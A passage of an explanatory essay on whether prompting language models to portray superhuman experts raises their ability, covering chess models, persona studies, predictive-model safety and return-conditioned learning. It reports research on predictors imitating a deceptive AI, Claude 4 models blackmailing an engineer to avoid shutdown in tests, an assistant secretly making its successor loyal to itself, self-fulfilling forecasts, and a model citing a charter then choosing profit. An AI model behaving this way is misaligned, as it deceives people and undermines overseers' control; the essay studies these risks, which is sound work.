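*Simulators* says that the model's power limits the skill of the characters it can portray, which matches Sutskever's condition that the network be smart enough. A prompt adds no layers or weights, so if a network has no way to factor a 600-digit number, asking it to answer as the greatest mathematician in history won't give it one.

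ALLIE showed a similar limit at ratings that people do reach. Several versions of it played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. One version was given a rating of 2500, in the top 0.4 per cent of players on the site, and always played its most likely move. Against opponents rated 2500, the versions that picked moves directly were much worse at matching their opponents' strength than one that also searched ahead. The searching version explored an average of 50 continuations per position, with more in positions where a person would think for longer, and played about as well as its opponents.

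A grandmaster can think for a minute about a difficult move, but a network that picks a move directly does about the same amount of computation every time. The rating determines which players the network imitates, but doesn't give it more time to compute. The search also favoured moves that led to a higher estimated chance of winning, which the rating couldn't do. ALLIE had learned to make these estimates from the results of human games, but the aim of winning came from the search program.

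A language model can do more computation in total by writing out intermediate steps, since it runs the network again for each token and can use what it has already written. Sutskever said in the same interview that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they had to do it mentally, but quite good when they could think out loud.

janus therefore advises users to lead a model through a process that seeks the truth, and not just to ask it the right question. Suppose someone asks a model for an article from 2,000 years in the future that explains how to solve AI alignment. Even if the model tried its best to work out the solution, *Simulators* argues, a finished article is probably a bad order in which to find it. Articles usually state their main result at the start and leave out the failed attempts. A model that writes from beginning to end would have to commit to a result before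 doing any of the work.

In most articles, the writer makes a claim and then argues for it, so a model that has written a wrong answer is likely to follow it with a defence instead of a correction. janus warns that a premature answer can turn the rest of the process into rationalisation. A better prompt might be the start of a researcher's notebook, in which the author tries an idea, checks it and gives it up if it fails.

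Checking matters a great deal when a solution takes many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps wrong 10 per cent of the time, it completes all ten correctly only 35 per cent of the time. If it also checks each step and corrects nine out of ten errors, this rises to 90 per cent. Such a process could produce results that no author in the training data had reached, even if an ordinary expert could take every step. The experiment with invented facts in the previous section is a small example, since the model combined facts from different experts much more reliably when it could write down the intermediate step.

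This is a more plausible way to get beyond human ability than asking for an optimal mind's conclusion, but it only works if the model can recognise its errors. People also publish much more finished work than rough working, so the model has fewer examples of the process to learn from. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way, so the prompt is only part of the reason a current assistant does it.

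### Player ratings and skill in chess models

Chess is a good way to test whether a model plays better when the context indicates a better player, because ratings measure the players' skill and a chess engine can evaluate the moves.

Changing the rating label given to Maia-2, the network in *Playing Dumb*, can greatly change how often it finds the best move. It found the best move only 14.4 per cent of the time when simulating the weakest players, 62.1 per cent at ratings between 1400 and 1599, and 89.4 per cent between 1800 and 1999. These figures exaggerate the usual effect of the rating, because *Playing Dumb* selected positions where the network blundered at the lowest setting and found the best move at higher ones.

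The label seems to change how the network uses the information it encodes more than it changes the information itself. The researchers trained classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, with little variation between rating settings. Amplifying internal features related to the relevant concept raised the network's success rate at the lowest ratings to 42.7 per cent, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent.

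Maia-2 already solved all of these positions at its highest setting, so the experiments don't test whether a higher setting could produce moves that the network had never found.

Other chess models receive the player's rating in ordinary language, as in *UniMaia* (2026), whose prompts sometimes also name the opening or time limit. The model generally predicts moves more accurately for higher-rated players, because stronger players are more consistent. This fits the expert calculation, since evidence of a strong player should concentrate the probability on fewer moves.

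Karvonen changed a network's estimate of skill directly, without a prompt. The two networks in this study had learned only from prediction, so they were the chess equivalent of base models. Karvonen recorded their average internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. Adding the difference to a network's internal numbers during play should make it predict a stronger player, and subtracting it should make it predict a weaker one. Each network then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300. The table gives the share of points that it won, with a draw counting as half:

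| Network and starting position | No change | Skill estimate raised | Skill estimate lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From a normal start, raising the estimate helped only a little, while lowering it made the networks play far worse. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the training games, whose average player had a rating of 1690, above the networks' own ability. The networks were already playing nearly as well as they could, so a higher estimate could improve their play only slightly.

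There was much more room for improvement in games that began with 20 random moves. Such games look as if terrible players are playing them, and Karvonen's classifier rated the players as weak in 99.4 per cent of them. Raising the skill estimate made the larger network win 2.6 times as many points, which suggests that much of its poor play came from predicting poor players.

Karvonen found that adding too large a multiple of the difference made the networks produce illegal moves and random characters. The direction from weak to strong play therefore doesn't simply continue past the strongest players in the data into superhuman play. But these small networks were weaker than the average player they learned from, so the result doesn't rule out useful extrapolation in a more capable one.

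Larger language models show similar effects less clearly. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes a program that played chess using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had also undergone post-training. Each prompt began like the record of a game between Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Carlini thought the ratings didn't matter much, but did not run a comparison without them.

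The training data may explain why such a label would make little difference. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper that says the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data included only players rated 1800 or higher. If GPT-3.5's data were similar, nearly every game it learned from was by a good player. In the expert calculation, e would then start close to 100 per cent, and the prompt couldn't raise it much.

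Even a prompt that suggests a great player doesn't always make the best move likely. When Carlini's prompt had White open with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which the king moves on the second turn, the model moved Black's king too. This is one of the worst replies available, but Carlsen and another grandmaster, Hikaru Nakamura, once played the same moves. The model's reply was a reasonable prediction of what a great player would do in a game that had started as a joke.

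Carlini also tested the model on puzzles where the same position was reached either by the real moves or by an absurd sequence. The model was only half as good after the absurd moves. They might have lowered its estimate of the players' skill, or they might have made its representation of the board less accurate. Karvonen's experiment with random moves favours the first explanation, because raising the skill estimate wouldn't obviously help a network that was representing the board incorrectly. But Karvonen used different and much smaller networks, so both effects could have contributed to Carlini's result.

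### Expert personas in language models

Outside chess, researchers have tested Sutskever's kind of request mostly on post-trained models. A typical prompt gives the model a persona, such as "You are a lawyer", before the question.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 such roles on open models from four families. The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. No role significantly improved the answers compared with using no role, and some made them worse. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others.

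When the researchers picked the best role for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose significantly. But their programs for choosing a role in advance often did no better than picking one at random. A gain from choosing in hindsight is weak evidence that the right role helps, because it would appear even if the roles had no real effect. If ten different prompts each had an independent 50 per cent chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

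More specific expert personas may do a little better. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine post-trained models on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Some personas were experts matched to the individual question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation for a question about ancient Crete. These personas helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the largest models, improved on 37 per cent of tasks when it played moderately specialised experts. Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22 per cent of tasks when it played very specialised experts, and improved on half as many.

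The study also gave the models personas with different levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate level. On average, each step up added only 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, or about 3.5 points over the whole range. The gap between real people with these levels of education would be much larger on tests of university-level physics and law. So the persona's education had some effect, but the models mostly answered from their own knowledge.

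Persona details unrelated to ability sometimes mattered more. Giving the persona a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among twelve names or six colours, which exaggerates the typical effect, but they also found significant drops on average. A favourite colour is hardly evidence of someone's ability, so effects like this suggest that a persona can interfere with a model's answers in ways unrelated to the kind of speaker it implies.

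Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss of accuracy. Their instruction-trained models answered 71.6 per cent of MMLU questions correctly without a persona, 68.0 per cent with a short expert persona and 66.3 per cent with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when given a mathematics expert persona.

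When an AI judge scored longer answers out of ten, the same expert personas raised scores by 0.60 for science questions and 0.65 for extracting information, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured format that suited the judge, not to additional knowledge. On one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. In these models, personas seem to affect the assistant's behaviour more than its knowledge.

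The expert calculation suggests one reason the gains in accuracy are small. Post-training has already taught these models to portray a knowledgeable assistant. If the chance of an expert author is already 95 per cent without a persona, the model is right 86.25 per cent of the time, and being certain that the author is an expert would add less than 4 points. An extra paragraph of instructions could easily distract the model enough to cancel that gain. Evidence about the author should help base models more, and Codex did write better code after correct examples than after buggy ones. But correct examples are much harder to fake than a claim to be an expert, so they should be stronger evidence.

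These persona studies can't settle whether Sutskever was right about superhuman ability. People wrote the test questions and knew the answers, so a model could get full marks by imitating the right human expert every time. A fair test would need problems that no one had solved when the model was trained, and a reliable way to check the model's answers. It would also compare a prompt to simulate a great mind with an ordinary prompt that gave the model as many tokens to work with.

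Hu and colleagues' results for reasoning models show why that comparison matters. They tested two models that had learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Every persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it fitted the task. On tasks that matched its expertise, the expert persona was no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think the extra context strengthened the models' chains of reasoning, and that the gain had little to do with which persona the prompt used.

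## What a model predicts when asked for text beyond human ability

A prompt that asks for the words of an optimal mind gives a model the start of a document that probably doesn't exist. A faithful predictor would continue it based on the most plausible explanation for such a document. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to use text predictors safely, examines what that explanation could be.

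"Conditioning Predictive Models" compares training data to pictures from a camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write things down, some of their writing reaches the web, and developers collect and filter it. A prompt can contain only what this camera could record. A user can therefore give the model an article that reports a cure for a disease, but can't directly condition its prediction on the cure being real.

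The model has to infer what the prompt leaves out from what else it has learned. Suppose a prompt mentions that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that has learned little about Hubinger might predict a return home to family, while one that has learned that Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area might predict that there has been an earthquake.

### Rival explanations for a full solution

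The paper's main example is a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". It is most likely an ordinary paper that discusses what a solution would involve. It could also be a story, an April Fools' joke, a prompt that someone wrote to get an answer from a model, or text written by an AI. It might also be a real solution by researchers, perhaps written after the model's training data ends.

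A user can add evidence, such as news reports and signed statements from experts that the solution works. The invented figures below show how this could change the balance among 10,000 possible documents with that title:

| Explanation | Documents with the title | Those that also have endorsements | Share of endorsed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper that only discusses the problem | 9,000 | 1 | 3% |
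| Fiction or parody | 800 | 2 | 7% |
| Prompt written by a user | 190 | 18 | 60% |
| Work of a powerful AI | 5 | 5 | 17% |
| Real solution by people | 5 | 4 | 13% |

The endorsements raise the chance of a real human solution from 0.05 to 13 per cent. But they also make a user's prompt the most likely explanation for the text, because a user can invent endorsements as easily as a title. A model that predicts the rest of a prompt might extend the question instead of answering it. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this, since nobody would pay for such a model.

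They tried the title on text-davinci-003, a post-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, at a temperature of zero. The model wrote an essay that began, "Unfortunately, there is no single solution". When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claimed to present a full solution.

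Hubinger and colleagues say the second text seems to be a real attempt, but they can't tell whether it was the model's best. The passage they print introduces "a set of principles and strategies" but doesn't give any. The new heading changed how the document's contents were described, which is poor evidence that it improved them.

Dating a document in the future may not get more advanced work from a model. Its training data includes people pretending to write from the future, but no text from after the data ends. A present-day author with a made-up date is therefore a good explanation for an article dated 2050.

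To test this, Hubinger and colleagues asked text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT-3.5 model, whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Because its judgements were so erratic, we can learn little from the test about how the model treated the future.

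### An exceptional chess game in 1990 and 2022

Some work is so good that a person is unlikely to have produced it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a prompt describing an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the best explanation for such a game would have been two exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine.

Suppose that in both 1990 and 2022 people play 99 per cent of recorded games and machines play the other 1 per cent, and that one human game in 10,000 is exceptional. If one machine game in a million is exceptional in 1990, an exceptional game has a 99.99 per cent chance of being human. If half of all machine games are exceptional in 2022, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. A game described as exceptional in 2022 is therefore probably a machine's, even though people play as well as before and machines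 play the same share of games.

In chess, this would help the user, because a model that predicts a machine's moves should play better than one that predicts a person's. It also gives Sutskever's request another way to succeed, because the most plausible source of superhuman insight might be an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 was already making this kind of inference. Given the title "The future of AI", text-davinci-002 wrote a bland article that ended, "This article was written by an AI writer." When they put the words "This article was written by" directly under the title, the model continued with "Sophia". They suggested that the model may have recognised the article's style as an AI's, or that a line about authorship at the end is more common in AI-written articles.

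The example is weak evidence. Post-training may have made the model more likely to mention AI, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, and Sophia is also the name of a well-known robot.

### Why asking for more could mean predicting a misaligned AI

Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting an AI becomes dangerous if that AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Their argument assumes that the model weighs explanations for the prompt by how probable they make it. As a user asks for more impressive work, or for the same work sooner, people become less likely to have produced it. A powerful AI that wanted to deceive its readers could produce or fake the document, so the request counts much less against that explanation.

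Let h be the probability that people produce the document. Let s be the probability that a deceptive AI already exists and would make the document appear. If these are the only two explanations, then

P(deceptive AI | document) = s / (s + h).

Suppose s is 1 in 10,000. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of producing the document, the chance that it came from the deceptive AI is 1 per cent. If people had a 1 in 10,000 chance, it is 50 per cent, and if they had a 1 in a million chance, it is 99 per cent. The model can make this inference without having seen such an AI, as long as it has learned from human writing that one could exist and might try to manipulate people.

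The model would then write what it predicts the deceptive AI would write, such as a plausible alignment plan that serves the AI's purposes. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this could do harm even if the model were no more intelligent than a person. They compare the model to a human researcher who tries to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should trust.

The estimate depends heavily on s, which combines the chance that a deceptive AI exists with the chance that it would produce this particular document. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI would know which prompts people would use and would arrange the world to match them. If only one in 1,000 such AIs did so, s would fall to 1 in 10 million. At the 1 in a million level of human achievement, the chance that a deceptive AI wrote the document would then be 9 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

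It is also uncertain whether the prediction would cause harm, since a weak model's imitation of a master manipulator might not persuade anyone. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading such a text would always be fatal. They haven't shown this, but it is a cautious assumption for planning.

If the argument is right, asking a predictor for alignment research is least useful when misaligned AIs are likely, which is when people most need the help. When misaligned AIs are unlikely, the answers are probably safe, but people would probably have been safe without them.

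### Keeping a human author likely

The simplest way to make a model less likely to predict fiction is to add evidence to the prompt that the document is real. The prompt could show the document online on several days other than 1 April, along with detailed technical reviews. But each addition makes the whole set of observations less likely to occur naturally, so evidence that rules out a joke can also make it more likely that the text is a prompt or the work of a deceptive AI.

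Developers could also mark each training document with its true date and web address. A prompt could then give a future date and a reliable site in the same format. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers commit to using only genuine labels in training, so that the model learns to predict text that fits the label, even if a user later gives a false one. The model might still process a strange label as a mistake or a forgery.

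Another approach is to describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for instance because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This lowers the chance that someone builds a dangerous AI later in the story, but not the chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence. Training only on older text would lower the second chance too, but would mean throwing away recent data.

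Developers could instead remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping that the model would then never predict an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, and a deceptive AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Developers such as Anthropic currently include text from other models deliberately.

Hubinger and colleagues put most hope in asking only for work that humans could do. They think a careful prompt might safely get anything that a group of highly capable people could do in, say, five years under perfect conditions. Asking for more than that practically guarantees that the model will predict an AI author. They also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver, because this makes it more likely to predict an AI author without improving the answer. A developer could try increasingly ambitious prompts and stop when the answers no longer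 improve.

The restriction has an awkward side effect. A model that predicts a helpful human will say it is human when a user asks.

Splitting a large project into modest requests that people could plausibly fulfil doesn't remove the risk that the model will predict what a deceptive AI would write. If each answer has an independent 1 per cent chance of being such a prediction, the chance of at least one in 100 answers is 63 per cent. Feeding each answer into the next request doesn't help either, because a prompt containing a year's research produced overnight is even harder to explain as human work than one in which the research took a year.

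### When a model predicts its own output

If a model recognised its own earlier words in its context, any continuation would be a correct prediction, because the next words would be whichever ones it wrote. Hubinger and colleagues think a model may find it easier to recognise its own text than to write text indistinguishable from a person's. They hope the model will still continue the text as if it had appeared on the web, but they can't guarantee it.

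Predictions can also change the events they describe. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a stock forecast that causes the fall it predicts. Suppose investors trust a model's forecasts. If it puts the chance of a crash at 20 per cent, they stay calm and the chance really is 20 per cent. If it puts the chance at 95 per cent, they sell, and the chance becomes 95 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected prediction loss is 0.50 for the first and 0.20 for the second. A model that chose its forecast to minimise its loss would therefore choose the 95 per cent forecast.

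Training on recorded text doesn't reward such steering. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this training doesn't discourage it either, because the data contain no cases where the model's forecast should have changed the outcome but didn't. What a model does when people act on its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

One remedy is to commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what happens in that case. This removes the forecast's direct effect. But other people may be using similar models that would probably give much the same forecast, so the model could still be predicting the effects of its own answer. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that avoiding this would probably require predicting a world with no powerful AIs.

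*The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024), a later essay by one of the paper's co-authors, instead proposes a separate prediction for each way people might respond. In the stock example, the model would give one forecast for what happens if investors sell and another for what happens if they don't.

### Whether networks infer hidden causes

All of this assumes that a network reasons backwards from a prompt to what produced it. Hubinger and colleagues list several alternatives, including a loose collection of rules of thumb. In the version posted on the AI Alignment Forum (2023), they set that option aside for very capable models because predicting people should require some ability to plan. They are unsure how a network turns its knowledge of the world into a prediction, and expect that only studying networks' internals will settle the question.

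Hudson accepts that a model which predicts the real world well may not be able to predict hypothetical worlds without further training. A commenter on the essay called the proposal to get safety research this way "extremely dubious", arguing that it would work only if models generalise almost exactly in line with the theory and users understand what a prompt implies to the model. The commenter added that users who just try prompts until the answers look better are selecting for answers that look good, much as reinforcement learning does. Another commenter still considered a predictor that imitates a deceptive AI "a huge and important problem".

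Networks infer some hidden causes of text. The chess models that Karvonen studied estimated players' strength from their moves, and Codex wrote worse code when given buggy examples. Learning to tell skilled writers from careless ones lowers the loss because both appear throughout the training text. But inferring that a secret superintelligence wrote a document would never have lowered the loss. A network would make that inference only if it had learned a very general way of explaining text and applied it far outside its training data.

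A much simpler process could also lead a model to predict a misaligned AI. Many stories and articles describe AIs that deceive people or resist being shut down. If the speaker in a prompt is an AI, a model trained on those texts could predict bad behaviour as a likely continuation without inferring anything about hidden authors.

### How writing about AI changes a model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

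The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, on scenarios that the synthetic documents covered and on others that they didn't:

| Training text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
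|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Writing about AI therefore changed what these models predicted an AI would do. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones didn't extend to new scenarios. After post-training, with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34 per cent of the time. But the model trained on extra text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of bad examples in the training text doesn't simply persist in the finished assistant.

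Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than acting in a realistic situation. The prompt also stated that the speaker was an AI, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model would infer from unusually good work that an AI wrote it.

Anthropic found a similar effect in larger models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety training had covered mostly ordinary chats, so in these situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

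The researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about the blackmail test. After a little more training on chats, the model chose blackmail 19 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a model trained without the documents and stories. In a related experiment, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

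The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments with added stories don't establish that, since good stories could reduce the blackmail regardless of its cause. Removing discussion of AI from the training text, as Tice and colleagues did, is a more direct test. It reduced misaligned choices but left many.

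Later training can easily undo such effects. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose ships' crews according to a fair-minded charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When 164 of those examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter, it followed the charter 13 per cent of the time.

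A predictor that treats examples as evidence might well do this. The other 8,028 examples fit both kinds of dispatcher, but the 164 fit only the kind that puts profit first. The change was hard to detect in conversation because both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often when asked.

The documents also had less effect on compliance with rules that the later examples didn't demonstrate. Even when every example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air complied with two rules missing from those examples only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that had never been given the charter.

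Baines and colleagues also trained a Gemma 4 model on the same kind of ambiguous task using reinforcement learning instead of examples. Without written reasoning, reading about the charter made almost no difference, and the model usually chose profit. When the model could reason in writing, it often discussed the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

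## Why conditioning on success differs from choosing what causes it

A prompt that asks for excellent work leaves it uncertain whether the text that follows is excellent. Developers could remove that uncertainty by adding to every training record a true statement of how well things turned out. A user could then ask for the continuation of a record that ended in success. But the model would still predict what people usually did before a result that good, while the user wants to know what to do to get one. For example, the records of lottery jackpot winners would all include buying a ticket, even though buying tickets is a poor way to make money.

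### A safe payoff and a gamble

Suppose a safe action always pays 8, while a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The recorded data contain each action half the time, along with the payoff. A model learns from these records to predict the action given the payoff. If β(a) is the share of records with action a, and g is the payoff, Bayes' rule gives the prediction

P(a | g) = β(a) P(g | a) / P(g).

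The probability of a payoff of 10, P(g = 10 | a), is 0 for the safe action and 0.1 for the gamble. A perfect predictor conditioned on a payoff of 10 therefore gambles every time and earns 1 on average. The best action is the safe one, because its average payoff, Σ g P(g | a), is 8.

| What the user asks for | Share of gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain imitation) | 50% | 4.5 |
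| A payoff of 10 | 100% | 1 |
| A payoff of at least 8 | 9% | 7.4 |
| A payoff of exactly 8 | 0% | 8 |

Asking for exactly 8 works, but the user has to know already that 8 is the best payoff anyone can rely on.

Sometimes no requested outcome will make a model choose the best action every time. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give an example in which every attempt either succeeds or fails. Suppose the better of two actions succeeds 90 per cent of the time but appears in only 10 per cent of the records. The worse action succeeds 10 per cent of the time and appears in the other 90 per cent. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, so a model asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds in 50 per cent of cases, whereas always picking the better action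 would succeed in 90 per cent.

They also proved when the two questions have the same answer. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has an unexpected outcome, α the smallest share of records from any starting point that reach the requested total, and H the number of steps, each of which pays between 0 and 1. The model then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

on average. If outcomes are certain, ε is zero and the model gets what the user asked for, provided that some records reached it. The bound is weakest for a rare result in an uncertain world, which is what a request for a spectacular success usually involves.

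Adding a token to a context always produces the same longer context, so writing text involves no chance in that respect. If a truthful checker had marked every reply on the Australian forum as correct or incorrect, a perfect predictor asked for a correct reply would always output "Canberra", although only 30 per cent of users gave that answer. On a new question, the model would still have to work out which reply would be marked correct. Chance also affects the result whenever it depends on something outside the text, such as whether a recommended investment makes money.

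### The Decision Transformer

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) starts from the observation that any recorded behaviour, however poor, is a correct example of how to get the result it got. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a GPT-style network on this idea. They wrote each record as a repeating sequence of the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The network learned to predict each action from everything before it, using the ordinary prediction loss for choices such as button presses and squared error for quantities such as the force on a joint.

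To use the network, a person sets a desired total reward. The network picks an action, the software lowers the target by the reward the action earned, and the cycle repeats. The reward is part of the network's context, and nothing in training pushes the network towards actions that earn more.

The Decision Transformer did well at offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner gets a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. On simulated robot walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Plain imitation averaged 46.4, and Conservative Q-Learning, a strong method that estimates the value of each action, averaged 63.9. Where data were plentiful, imitating only the best 10 per cent of the records worked about as well as the Decision Transformer. On Atari video games, where data were scarcer, this selective imitation did much worse than the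 Decision Transformer, probably because the Decision Transformer could also learn from the poor records.

*Simulators* calls the Decision Transformer a "supreme counterexample" to the idea that an imitator can't exceed its demonstrators, because it matched the best offline methods "despite being trained on random trajectories". This claim merges two separate results. The model achieved its high benchmark scores after training on records of trained or partly trained agents. Chen and colleagues trained it on purely random behaviour only for two small tasks.

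One task was to find short paths through a network of 20 points after training on 1,000 random walks. The model's paths were nearly as short as possible, and 15.8 per cent of them joined pieces of different walks. In the other task, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random behaviour succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for a Decision Transformer trained on 10,000 random attempts. But a model trained to imitate only the successful attempts did just as well, at 95.1 per cent. The random data already contained about 300 successes, so the model only had to pick out good behaviour from the data.

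The joined paths do support janus's broader point that a model can sometimes do better than the best single record in its data. Chen and colleagues also report that on Seaquest, one of the Atari games, the model could sometimes follow a request for a higher score than any in its data. But it was a weak player, averaging 2.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional scores 100.

### Luck and skill

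The gamble problem is hard to see in the usual benchmarks because chance plays little part in them, so Paster, McIlraith and Ba built tasks where it matters for *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, and two gambles have negative average rewards. One of the gambles sometimes gives exactly 1, so a perfect predictor conditioned on a reward of 1 chooses that gamble a third of the time, and its average reward across all its choices is −0.17. The Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 even with the target reward that worked best, while CQL always got 1.

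They also used a simplified version of 2048, a puzzle in which players slide numbered tiles together and new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of its games and CQL won 70 per cent. Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, did not help the Decision Transformer. More data only makes the model better at predicting which actions came before a win, including wins that came from luck.

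Paster and colleagues proved that a model of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that someone reached it reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. A payoff of 10 fails this test because it implies that the gamble succeeded. They fix this by grouping records by what the agent did and labelling each record with its group's average payoff. In the example above, every gamble would be labelled 1, even the winning ones, and every safe choice would be labelled 8. A user who asked for the highest label would then get the safe action. With labels like these, their model won 81 per cent of its games of 2048. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly separates what an agent controls from what it doesn't, but replaces the average with a learned summary of what happens later.

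*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) traces the problem to the definition of success. It proves that conditioning on success never lowers performance if "success" matches what the user cares about. For payoffs between 0 and 10, one can count each record as a success with a probability of one tenth of its payoff. The safe action then succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the gamble 10 per cent. The safe action makes up 0.40/0.45, or 89 per cent, of the successes, and a model that imitates them earns 7.2 on average instead of 4.5. If the model generates new records and repeats the process, the average rises to 7.9. Refreshing the records after every small update turns this procedure into a basic form of reinforcement learning.

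The guarantee can be of little use, though, because the improvement can be very small. For a single choice, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. If one action succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and another 50.5 per cent, and the records contain each equally often, conditioning on success raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Always choosing the better action would raise it to 50.5 per cent. Conditioning therefore achieves only 1 per cent of the possible improvement, even with unlimited data.

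Raising the threshold for success can speed this up. Russo simulated 99 options with highly variable payoffs averaging 0.5, and one steady option averaging 0.9. A moderately high threshold worked better than the faithful definition of success, because the steady option met it much more reliably than the others. When the threshold rose further, the variable options met it more often than the steady one, and performance fell below that of the original records.

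### Joining good parts of different records

Even when chance plays no part, a model conditioned on results can miss a good plan if nobody has carried out the whole plan. Suppose one driver goes from Ashby to Milton in one hour, then spends five hours on a slow road to the coast. Another takes five hours to reach Milton from elsewhere, then one hour on a fast road to the coast. The best trip from Ashby combines the first driver's route to Milton with the second driver's road to the coast and takes two hours, but neither driver made that trip.

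A method that estimates the value of each situation finds this trip easily. It learns from the second driver that the coast is one hour from Milton, and adds the hour from Ashby. A model that predicts actions from the total result has been trained only on six-hour trips from Ashby, so what it does when asked for a two-hour trip depends on how the network happens to generalise. If its input also includes the route so far, then in all its training examples, drivers from Ashby take the slow road out of Milton.

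Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that such models can't join records in general, even with infinite data. They also give an example with deterministic outcomes in which the number of records needed grows as 10 to the power of H/2, where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task would need about 10 billion. So many are needed because only a high enough total reveals the better first move, and the recorded behaviour almost never achieves one. Chen and colleagues' joined paths show that a network sometimes generalises well enough to join records anyway, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls joining records "the central limitation" of the Decision Transformer.

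### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

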